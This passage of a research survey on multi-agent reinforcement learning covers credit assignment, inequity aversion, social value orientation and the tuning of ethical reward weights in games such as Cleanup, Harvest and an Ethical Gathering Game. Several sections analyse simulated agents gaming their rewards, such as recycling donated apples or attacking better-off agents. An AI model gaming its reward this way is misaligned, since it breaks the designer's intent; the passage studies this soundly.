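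## Giving each agent its share of credit and blame

Fairness and total well-being are properties of a group, so when several agents act at once and the group's score improves, the score doesn't show which of them helped. A reward based on that score can credit an agent for something another agent did, or penalise it for something it couldn't prevent. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*.

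### Individual, shared and difference rewards

Suppose four agents share an orchard beside a river, and apples grow only while the river is clean. One agent cleans the river, a fast picker collects 8 apples, a slow picker collects 2, and the fourth agent idles. Without the cleaner, only 2 apples would have grown. Without the fast picker, the slow one would have collected 7, and without the slow picker, the fast one would have collected all 10.

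| Agent | Individual reward | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0 | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Fast picker | 8 | 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Slow picker | 2 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Idler | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

With individual rewards, agents get nothing for cleaning the river, so they learn to pick apples until the river is too dirty for any to grow. A shared reward gives agents a reason to clean, but an idle agent receives just as much as one that cleans. The idle agent still has the right incentive, because it could raise the total reward by helping. But most changes in its reward come from what the others do, so it may learn that idling earns a high reward.

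David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the *difference reward* in 1999. It subtracts from the group's score $G$ the score the group would have had without the agent's contribution:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action such as doing nothing. The second term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so an action that raises the group's score by 1 also raises the agent's reward by 1, as under a shared reward, but the agent no longer earns anything for other agents' work. The four difference rewards add up to 11, although there were only 10 apples, because each reward measures how much the agent's action added to the group's score compared with the default action, not the agent's share of the harvest.

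### A difference reward for equity

Chaput and colleagues used difference rewards to train their simulated buildings to share energy fairly. They measured inequality with the Hoover index, the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal. If $c_i$ is now household $i$'s comfort and $\bar c$ is the average, the index is

$$H = \frac{\sum_i |c_i - \bar c|}{2\sum_i c_i}.$$

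Equity is $1 - H$, and each household's reward is the whole group's equity minus the group's equity without that household. If three households have comforts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the absolute deviations from it add up to 0.6, so $H = 0.6/3.6$, or 0.167, and equity is 0.833.

| Household | Comfort | Equity of the other two | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.944 | −0.111 |
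| B | 0.5 | 0.808 | +0.026 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.857 | −0.024 |

Household A gets the largest penalty, as one would hope. But C, the worst-off, is also penalized, because the other two households are more equal to each other than all three are together. This is a perverse way to assign blame, since C may just have received too little energy.

The penalty doesn't necessarily teach C the wrong behaviour. If C could raise its own comfort to 0.5 without affecting the others, its reward would rise by 0.026, exactly as much as the group's equity. The incentive goes wrong when one household's action changes another's comfort. Suppose A can give up 0.1 of its comfort, either by using less energy to nobody's benefit or by giving the energy to C:

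| A's choice | Comforts of A, B and C | Group equity | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.833 | −0.111 |
| Use less, helping nobody | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.863 | −0.082 |
| Give to C | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.889 | −0.111 |

Giving leads to the fairest result, but it earns A no more than keeping everything does, and A earns the most by giving up energy without helping anyone. The formula removes A from the list but leaves C's comfort at 0.5, as though C would have had the extra energy even without A.

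Chaput and colleagues instead describe a comparison with the equity "if the agent did not act", which could mean several things. If A's default is to keep its energy, giving earns it 0.056, using less earns 0.029 and keeping everything earns 0, which is the right order. If the default is to consume nothing while the others' comforts stay the same, A and C each earn 0.167, so the reward is the same for the best-off and worst-off households. Choosing the default is therefore partly a moral decision about what an agent may do without earning praise or blame. Deleting one number doesn't show how the default would affect everyone else, so the designer also has to work that out.

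### Replaying a moment without the agent

Working out those effects usually means rerunning the simulation for each agent from exactly the same moment. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator that can do this and compared three rewards with the same learning algorithm. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid. The shared reward penalises all eight agents for any new burning. The local reward is an individual reward that each agent gets for treating ground on or next to the fire. For each agent's difference reward, the simulator replays the step without that agent's treatment and measures how much more would have burned.

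The burn score below is the average burning time across the map, so lower is better. Each figure summarises eight training runs, tested on 30 new fires. Under the changed rules, ground crews must carry water, and firelines (strips of cleared ground) can start from burned areas.

| Reward | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local | 24.7% | 17.5% |
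| Difference | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The difference reward beat both alternatives in every matched pair of runs. The local reward did worse, probably because it also gives agents credit for treatments that save nothing. Although fighting fires isn't an ethical test, a fairness score poses the same problem of separating one agent's effect from the others'.

A replay must also repeat the same random events. When Moghaddasi randomized the fire's spread anew in each replay, 47% of the credits were negative, even though treating ground can never make a fire worse in this simulator. The method also replays only one step, so it gives no credit for a fireline that stops the fire later. A reward for preventing harm would undervalue prevention in the same way.

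When researchers cannot replay events, they often train a neural network to predict the group's return for each action an agent might have taken. Moghaddasi's agents did no better using credit from such networks than using the shared reward, with a burn score of 27.0%. Four of the networks predicted the group's return well but overstated the credit for individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A network that predicts a group's results accurately may therefore give poor estimates of each agent's contribution to them.

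Some replays are easier with teams of language models, because a program can delete one agent's message and let the rest continue. But the remaining agents may rarely have worked with a message missing. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that when several agents describe parts of a scan and another combines their findings, the difference in outcome also reflects how well the combining agent handles an unfamiliar gap in its input.

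### Harm with more than one cause

In the wildfire simulator, two crews that treat the same ground in the same way both get a difference reward of 0, since removing either one wouldn't change the outcome. This problem is more troubling for blame. Suppose two factories each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river, a loss of 10. If either factory were removed, the other would still have killed the fish, so both also get a difference reward of 0.

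*Shapley values*, an idea from cooperative game theory, average an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could have joined the group. Whichever factory joins first causes the whole loss and the second adds nothing, so each averages −5. Shapley values take a lot of computation for large groups, because the number of possible subgroups doubles with every extra agent and passes a million at 20. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models and assigns credit by removing one agent at a time, cites avoiding this computation as an advantage of its simpler method. That method is reasonable for a group score such as profit, but it is hard to defend for serious harm, because two agents who would each have caused the harm alone both escape blame.

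### Making agents care about others' rewards

A designer can avoid measuring contributions by adding other agents' rewards to each agent's own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a simple version for a group of $n$ agents:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k$$

At $\lambda_i = 0$ the agent is selfish, and if every agent's $\lambda$ is $n-1$, they all receive the shared reward. In the prisoner's dilemma from the background section, defecting raises the agent's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so cooperating is the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds one third. The credit problem remains, because in the orchard with $\lambda = 1$, the cleaner and the idler would both earn 3.33 from the others' apples.

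Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind tried more elaborate versions in two games that are still standard tests. Both are grid worlds in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and sees only the area around it.

- In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if agents leave it to clean a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing.
- In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Picking quickly pays at first but ruins the orchard.

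Agents can also fine one another, which costs the user 1 and the target 50.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that economists use to explain why people give up money for fairness. Since agents eat apples at different moments, the method first keeps a running total for each agent, $e_i \leftarrow \delta e_i + r_i$, in which older rewards gradually fade because $\delta$ is below 1. The agent's reward then becomes

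$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best settings were $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If one of five agents has a running total of 4 and the rest have 0, the guilt term lowers the rich agent's reward by 0.2 at that step, while the envy term lowers each poor agent's reward by 5.

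The two terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to keep the river clean, though two of them did most of the cleaning. The envy term didn't help, since fining someone doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single agent with the envy term preserved the orchard by fining agents that picked too much. The fines wasted a large part of the group's reward.

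Timing seems to explain much of the benefit. Overpicking harms the group long afterwards, but the agent falls behind or pulls ahead immediately, so the penalty comes soon after its cause. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. They also found that agents with the guilt term were easy to exploit, and that cooperation lasted only when most of the group had the term.

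### Evolved rewards

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues replaced the hand-written formula with a tiny neural network that turns every agent's recent rewards into a bonus or penalty. They trained 50 agents in groups of five. From time to time, the program copied the more successful networks with small random changes.

When each agent had its own reward network and the program chose groups at random, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, which earned about 0. A network that makes its agent help others lowers that agent's own score, so selection tends to remove the network. Wang and colleagues then gave all five agents in a game the same reward network and judged it by the group's total score, while still judging each agent's policy by that agent's own score. Groups trained this way did as well as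 those with inequity aversion.

Separate reward networks also succeeded when the program matched cooperative agents with one another. Both solutions require control over more than one agent, either to give everyone the same reward or to decide who plays with whom.

### Social value orientation

The penalties in inequity aversion aim at equal rewards. *Social value orientation*, a concept from psychology, lets each agent have its own target. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the target as an angle:

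$$\theta_i = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta_i\big|$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the other agents' average reward and $w$ is a weight. An agent that earns 4 while the others average 1 has an angle of 14°. Equal rewards give 45°, and 90° means that all the reward goes to the others. McKee and colleagues trained some populations in which all agents had the same target angle and others in which the targets varied around an average. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index. This version of Harvest has separate patches of apples.

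| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a target of 45° almost never kept the river clean. The angle depends only on how the agents share the apples, so they can meet the target while collecting almost none. Equality-seeking agents did something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gave them equal but low rewards. The altruistic populations earned much more but shared it unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them, and a few specialised in eating while the rest supported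 them.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because mixed populations had higher median returns in both games. But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the advantage of the mixed populations that averaged 75° could come from a better average target instead of from diversity. Mixed and uniform populations had the same average target only at 45°. There, the mixed populations earned slightly more on average, but their results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance.

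### What later experiments changed

Newer experiments support the finding that a high group total can hide an unfair division of labour. In *SocialJax* (2025), agents trained on a common reward sometimes left apples for others and, in extreme cases, picked none. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a four-agent version of Cleanup in which a collective reward led one agent to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

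The success of inequity aversion in Cleanup has held up less well. The method failed to produce effective learning in that four-agent version. In a two-agent version, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that it made rewards more equal mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner, not because the pair cleaned more. Agents whose reward combined altruism and fairness learned more slowly but finished with significantly more apples. These experiments used different learners and group sizes from those of Hughes and colleagues, so they show that the original result depends on the setting but don't refute it.

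The difficulty arises partly because the formula compares rewards, although the dilemma is about who does the work. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) instead penalises an agent mainly for having a worse reputation than its peers. Reputation depends on how much an agent contributes, so a free rider can't remove the penalty by sharing a few apples.

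To compare rewards, agents also need to know what others have earned. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's running total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested a version in which agents estimated how well others were doing from a partial view of the map. Inequity-averse agents without memory earned nothing in Cleanup, and those with memory collected only about 400 apples, compared with 1,725 for the study's own method. The estimates were wrong in unfamiliar parts of the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

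A more basic problem is that inequity aversion and social value orientation can treat a difference in agents' circumstances as a difference in conduct. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind however well they behaved, and the penalties made them stop moving. With social value orientation, the low earners learned to target the high earners with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, because this narrowed the gap.

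Their remedy is to compare each agent with its own record before comparing it with others:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. Demir and colleagues also let designers give more influential agents a larger social penalty, and let agents pass on estimates of rewards they couldn't observe. With these changes, both groups of agents cooperated and the targeted attacks stopped.

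The rescaling makes sense if the rewards are just in different units, but it is harder to justify if they measure how well off the agents are. An agent whose running total has never exceeded 0.1 scores 1 whenever it reaches 0.1, the same as an agent at its own maximum of 10. The two would then count as equal in the reward, even if the first agent is poor only because the others have always taken its share.

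## Setting rewards so that ethical behaviour is stable when all agents learn

When only one agent learns, a large enough weight on the ethical reward makes the most ethical policy the most rewarding one, so the agent has no reason to abandon it. If several agents learn at once, an agent's gain from behaving badly depends on the other agents' policies, which keep changing. The designer therefore needs a weight at which ethical behaviour is each agent's best response to the others.

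### When one agent's weight is not enough

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a Nash equilibrium in a game with one agent is just an optimal policy. With several agents, how much of one objective an agent must give up for another depends on the other agents' policies, as *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) explains.

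Suppose an agent earns an ethical reward of 1 for keeping a rule and 0 for breaking it. Two fishing boats share a lake with a catch limit. Overfishing gains a boat 3 if the other keeps to the limit, because plenty of fish remain, but only 1 if both overfish. Two delivery firms share roads with a speed limit. Speeding gains a firm 1 if its rival keeps to the limit, but 3 if its rival speeds, because a slower firm would lose its customers.

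| | Gain from breaking the rule if the other keeps it | Gain if the other breaks it | Both keeping the rule is a Nash equilibrium | Keeping the rule pays whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boats | 3 | 1 | weight above 3 | weight above 3 |
| Delivery firms | 1 | 3 | weight above 1 | weight above 3 |

If a designer trains one boat while the other always overfishes, a penalty weight of 2 is enough to make the first boat keep to the limit. If the second boat then starts learning under the same reward, overfishing gains it 3 and incurs a penalty of only 2, because the first boat now keeps to the limit. The second boat therefore continues to overfish, and the pair settles with only the first boat keeping to the limit.

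At a weight of 2, the delivery firms have two equilibria. If both drive slowly, neither gains by speeding. If both speed, neither gains by slowing down. Where they end up depends on how they start. Only a weight above 3 removes the bad equilibrium, because keeping to the limit is then a *dominant* policy, one that earns an agent at least as much as any alternative whatever the others do:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \rho_{-i}) \ge J_i(\rho_i, \rho_{-i}) \quad \text{for all policies } \rho_i \text{ and } \rho_{-i}.$$

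If every agent has a dominant policy, these policies together form a *dominant equilibrium*. Its requirements are stronger than those of a Nash equilibrium, but it is much easier to learn because each agent can find its dominant policy without working out what the others will do.

### Ethical policies and ethical equilibria

In 2023 Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, who had proved the guarantee for a single agent, extended it to Markov games. The ethical reward again has a normative and an evaluative part, and every agent receives the same ethical reward for the same act. The extension rests on these definitions:

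- An *ethical policy* achieves the highest possible return on both parts of the ethical reward, given the other agents' policies.
- A *best-ethical policy* has the highest task return among the ethical policies.
- In an *ethical equilibrium*, every agent follows an ethical policy given what the others do. In a *best-ethical equilibrium*, every agent follows a best-ethical one.

Written out, the first condition is

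$$J_i^{\text{norm}}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{\rho_i} J_i^{\text{norm}}(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_i^{\text{eval}}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{\rho_i} J_i^{\text{eval}}(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

An ethical equilibrium is stable only for agents that put ethics first. The two delivery firms are in an ethical equilibrium whenever both drive slowly, even if ethical reward has zero weight and both would rather speed. The designer must find a weight $w$ that makes the best-ethical equilibrium a dominant equilibrium for agents that maximise task reward plus $w$ times ethical reward.

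Designers who control how the agents learn, and not only their rewards, can make them rank ethics first, which may be easier. The 2023 team tried this with a lexicographic form of Q-learning in a small game where two agents gather apples to survive. Both agents survived when they ranked ethics first, but the weaker one died when they ranked the task first. This option isn't available to a designer who only sets the rewards for other people's agents.

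### The exact procedure

The 2023 procedure breaks the problem into single-agent problems, which the earlier algorithm can solve.

1. *Find the target policies.* Fix all the other agents at arbitrary policies, such as standing still. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the designer computes its best policy with ethics ranked first. Repeat for every agent.
2. *Find the weight.* Fix all the other agents at their target policies and calculate the smallest ethical weight that makes agent $i$ prefer its own. Repeat for every agent and keep the largest weight.

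The team gives every agent the same weight, so they keep the largest one. They thought it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good conduct.

It is odd to assume that the other agents' policies stay fixed when those agents will soon be learning. The assumption does no harm if each agent has a single policy that is best, with ethics ranked first, whatever the others do, because any assumption about the others then leads to the same answer. The procedure's first condition is that such policies exist. The team proves that if they do and the environment is finite, some finite weight makes them a dominant equilibrium. The proof resembles the single-agent one.

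The second condition determines whether step 2 finds that weight. Step 2 considers only an agent's temptation when all the others behave ethically, so it guarantees a Nash equilibrium. For the equilibrium to be dominant as well, temptation must be strongest when the others behave ethically. The fishing boats meet this condition, but the delivery firms do not. For the firms, step 2 would return a weight just above 1, and speeding together would remain an equilibrium. A weight above 3 would solve the problem, but the calculation would not show the designer that it is needed.

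The team had in mind situations where a few agents can do all the good needed, such as rescuing a child from a pond. They had no general test for whether an environment meets the first condition, and left developing one to future work.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

The team ran its test in the Ethical Gathering Game. In the original version, two agents collect apples on a 4 × 3 grid and each needs 10 to survive. If both reach an apple at the same time, the more efficient agent gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

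| Event | Task reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Each step with too few apples to survive | −1 | 0 |
| Donating a surplus apple | −1 | +0.7 |
| Taking from the box with enough apples already | +1 | −1 |

With a box that held five apples, the less efficient agent needed an ethical weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so the team used 2.6 for both. The weight was 2.2 for a box that held one apple and 1.9 for a box that held 15. Without ethical rewards, the less efficient agent failed to survive in 60% of 50 test runs. With ethical rewards, both agents survived every run, whatever the size of the box.

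The team argued informally that the game meets their conditions because, in a given state, donating a surplus apple earns $0.7w - 1$ whatever the other agent does. This holds for the immediate reward, but the other agent can fill the box, after which further donations earn nothing.

There is a more serious problem with the claim that the size of the donation reward doesn't matter. According to the team, replacing 0.7 with any other positive number, such as 2.34, would lead to the same behaviour, because the procedure would adjust the weight. But an agent with enough apples can take one from the box and put it straight back. Leaving discounting aside, this earns

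$$(1 - w) + (-1 + 0.7w) = -0.3w,$$

so it never pays. With a donation reward of 2.34, it would earn $+1.34w$, and raising the weight would only make the trick more profitable. The theorem on rescaling assumes that one policy can be best on both parts of the ethical reward. In this game the highest evaluative return goes to an agent that endlessly recycles apples, which breaks the norm against taking them. Strictly speaking, the game fails that assumption at 0.7 as well, although the penalty is then large enough to prevent the trick. A designer has to get the balance between praise and blame right before looking for a weight.

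### Learning the target and searching for the weight

The exact procedure stores a table entry for every state and action. Even the small game needed a simplified description of the apple counts to reduce its states from more than five million to 18,432. The full-sized map with five agents has more than $10^{64}$ states, too many to store in any table.

*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces both exact calculations with training runs. Each agent sees only part of the map and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a neural-network policy in small steps.

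The first run produces a *reference policy* for the whole group, which shows roughly how ethically the agents can behave in this environment. For this run, the team wrote a multi-agent version of PPO that optimises ethical return first and improves task return only where this doesn't reduce ethical return.

To test a weight $w$, the designer trains a new group on the weighted sum of the two rewards, with no ranking, and compares its ethical returns with those of the reference group. The weight passes if

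$$\Big|\sum_i \big[J_i^{\text{ethical}}(\pi_w) - J_i^{\text{ethical}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big| < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance, set to 4 in the experiments. Each test is a full training run, so the team uses binary search to keep the number down. The pseudocode appears in Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The search starts with an interval whose lower end is too small and whose upper end is presumably large enough. It tests the midpoint, keeps the lower half of the interval if the midpoint passes and the upper half if it fails, and stops when the interval is no wider than 0.2.

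The team searched from 0 to 10 in two environments, one with two efficient agents out of five and one with four. The final intervals imply these results:

| Test | Two efficient agents: weight | Passed? | Four efficient agents: weight | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.25 | No | 1.25 | No |
| 4 | 1.875 | No | 1.875 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.1875 | No | 1.5625 | No |
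| 6 | 2.34375 | No | 1.71875 | Yes |

The search returns the lowest weight that passed, which was 2.5 in the first environment and about 1.72 in the second. Each design took seven training runs, including the one for the reference policy. A cautious designer can start with a high upper limit, because searching from 0 to 100 would need only three more tests.

Binary search works only if every weight above the threshold passes and every weight below it fails. Neural-network training is partly random, so a weight near the threshold might pass in one run and fail in the next. The team ran each test only once, so a single misleading result would send the search permanently into the wrong half of the interval. The pseudocode also never tests the upper limit of 10, so if every midpoint failed, it would return 10 as though that weight had passed.

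### Five agents and a donation box

In the larger game, an agent needs 40 apples to survive a season of 500 steps. An efficient agent that reaches an apple has an 85% chance of getting it, and an inefficient one has a 15% chance. The donation box holds 15 apples. Inefficient agents cannot survive unless efficient ones help them.

After finding the weights, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents that learned independently, with no shared network. They then recorded how often all five survived:

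| Agents | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group, ethics ranked first | 100% | 99% |
| Independent learners with the chosen weight | 100% | 98% |
| Agents trained without ethical rewards | 10% | 66% |

Efficient agents learned to donate their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they needed them. This is good evidence that the weights work in this game and don't depend on the shared training used in the search.

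The weakest agent fared worse among the independent learners than in the reference group, which the survival rates do not show. In the environment with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's task return was −18.10 among the independent learners and −7.93 in the reference group. An agent loses 1 for each step it spends short of apples, so the inefficient agent was probably in need for longer among the independent learners. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had become better at gathering, which left less for the others. The test for a sufficient weight would not detect this, because it uses only ethical returns, which depend on giving rather than on the recipient's welfare. The test also sums the agents' differences, so one agent's extra donations can offset another's failure to donate.

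### Why the weights exceed the break-even point

Donating a surplus apple reduces task reward by 1 and adds $0.7w$ in ethical reward, so the immediate net reward is positive when $w$ exceeds $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. Both weights are above this threshold, but in the environment with two efficient agents even a weight of 2.34 failed, although each donation gave a net reward of 0.64.

The time a donation takes may account for much of the gap. Suppose a well-fed agent needs $m$ steps on average to collect an apple, and one more to donate it. If it only gathers, it earns 1 every $m$ steps. If it also donates each apple, the task rewards cancel out and it earns $0.7w$ every $m+1$ steps. Donating is then the better policy when

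$$w > \frac{m+1}{0.7\,m}.$$

An agent that finds an apple every five steps needs a weight above 1.71, and one that finds an apple every two steps needs 2.14. Efficient agents probably find apples faster when two of them compete instead of four, which would explain why the environment with two efficient agents needed the larger weight. This rough calculation ignores discounting and the limited space in the box, but it shows why a designer can't work out the ethical weight from the reward table alone. An agent that does a good act also gives up whatever else it could have done with the time, and how much that is worth depends on the other agents.

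### A shorter search, and the cost of too much weight

In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) used a different search in a version of the game where the survival threshold was 15 apples and the box held 10. They trained one group of agents with a deliberately large weight of 10 to get the reference policy, and a second group with a weight of 0. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which the two policies would give the same total reward, then took the largest of these weights. The table gives the returns of the two efficient agents.

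| Ethical weight | Agent 3: task | Agent 3: ethical | Agent 5: task | Agent 5: ethical | All five survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.82 | −0.53 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 0% |
| 10 | −137.98 | 20.92 | −164.65 | 15.33 | 100% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 | 20.93 | −138.02 | 15.95 | 100% |

For agent 5, ethical conduct lowers the task return by 39.32 and raises the ethical return by 15.61, so the two policies score equally when the ethical return has a weight of about 2.5. For agent 3, they score equally at about 2.1. The team added a small margin to the larger weight and trained a third group at 2.6. This group behaved as ethically as the reference group and committed no unethical acts in 1,000 test runs, so the search ended after three training runs instead of seven.

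The calculation compares a world where everyone is ethical with one where nobody is. Testing for a Nash equilibrium means checking whether one agent would gain by misbehaving while the rest keep donating. An agent that stopped donating in a generous group might gain more than the calculation shows, as the fishing boats do. The weight of 2.6 is therefore a well-informed guess, and the evidence for it is the behaviour of the third group.

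The last two rows also show why designers look for the smallest sufficient weight. Raising it from 2.6 to 10 brought almost no ethical benefit and lowered both agents' task returns. Weights of 5 or more had a similar effect in the binary search. In theory, any weight above the threshold favours the same policies, but very large ethical rewards can destabilise a neural network's training and mask the effect of the task reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that paying the rewards may cost money once the agents are in use, and that designers should interfere with an environment as little as they can.

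### A similar threshold for sharing rewards

Other researchers have looked for the smallest intervention that makes cooperation stable without an ethical reward. In *reward exchange*, each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's *self-interest level* as the largest $s$ at which players still prefer to cooperate. In the background section's prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by cooperating once its partner's reward counts more than a third as much as its own, which happens when $s$ is below three quarters.

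Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated this threshold by training neural-network agents in larger games. They first raised the number of players one at a time, with no sharing. In a version of Harvest, groups of two to four kept the orchard productive, but groups of five to seven stripped it bare. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does by overpicking. Incentives that work for a few learners can therefore fail when more join, even though the rules stay the same.

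They then lowered $s$ in steps until the seven agents recovered. The highest value that worked was about 29% in Harvest and 25% in Cleanup. At 29%, each agent gives almost 12% of its reward to each of the other six.

This search's results are more convincing than those of the ethical weight search because Willis and colleagues repeated each training run with five random starting points, used a statistical test to decide which shares were sufficient, and started from agents that had already learned to be selfish. When they started from agents that had never met another player, cooperation emerged even at shares slightly above the threshold, though more slowly. They warn that a selfish equilibrium may still exist at those shares, and that agents already in it might not get out.

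The gathering experiments trained agents from scratch under the ethical rewards. They show that such agents can reach the ethical equilibrium, but not that agents that had already learned unethical behaviour would abandon it. A simple way to find out would be to start the final test from the agents trained without ethical rewards.

### Where the guarantees stop

There is no proof that the approximate method works. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may settle on a poor policy, so both the reference policy and the weight are approximations. Their definition of an ethical environment also requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium be best-ethical. There may be others, as there are for the delivery firms at a weight of 2, so even with perfect learning, which one the agents reach depends on how they learn. Their stated aim is an environment where agents behave ethically whatever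 algorithm they use, but their experiments covered only closely related versions of PPO in variants of a single game.

Both the exact and the approximate method also take the ethical reward as given. The binary search would work equally well for any second objective, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note, including a mistaken one. If the designer had rewarded hoarding instead of donating, the search would have found the smallest weight that made hoarding stable. The agents would then be harder to correct through their own learning, because any agent that departed from the mistaken norm would lose reward.

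The gathering game involves one moral value, beneficence. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with guarantees for several ranked values, but only for a single agent. For teams, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) outlines a way to turn a ranked list of moral priorities into one weighted reward, with the task ranked last. It assumes that the agents cooperate on a common task, so it does not address the main difficulty here, that each agent may gain by leaving the ethical work to the others.

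## Training among agents that follow different ethics or none

The ethical weights in the previous section work when a designer can set every agent's rewards. On a public road or in an online market, other people's agents have their own reward functions, and some will get more reward by exploiting agents that cooperate. A well-behaved agent then needs a way to protect itself or to change which behavior the others are rewarded for.

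### Retaliation against defectors

Selfish learners exploited most of the moral agents in the 2023 pairings because an agent that always cooperates gives a defector no reason to stop defecting. Raising the ethical weight doesn't help, because it only makes the exploited agent more likely to cooperate.

A conditional rule removes the incentive. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. These are a selfish partner's rewards in the background section's prisoner's dilemma, round by round:

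| Selfish partner's policy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … |
| Always defect | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | 4, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Alternate, defecting first | 4, 3, 4, 3, … | 4, 0, 4, 0, … |

Always cooperating is at least as good as either alternative once the discount factor reaches one third, as with the permanent retaliation in the background section. Tit-for-tat also loses little against a permanent defector. It earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, only 1 less in total than if it had defected from the start.

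Selfish learners may still settle on mutual defection before they discover such a rule. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studied *reactive strategies*, which, like tit-for-tat, depend only on the partner's last move. It found that when a whole population learns at once, differences in learning rates can prevent the learners from settling on mutual defection.

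### Choosing partners

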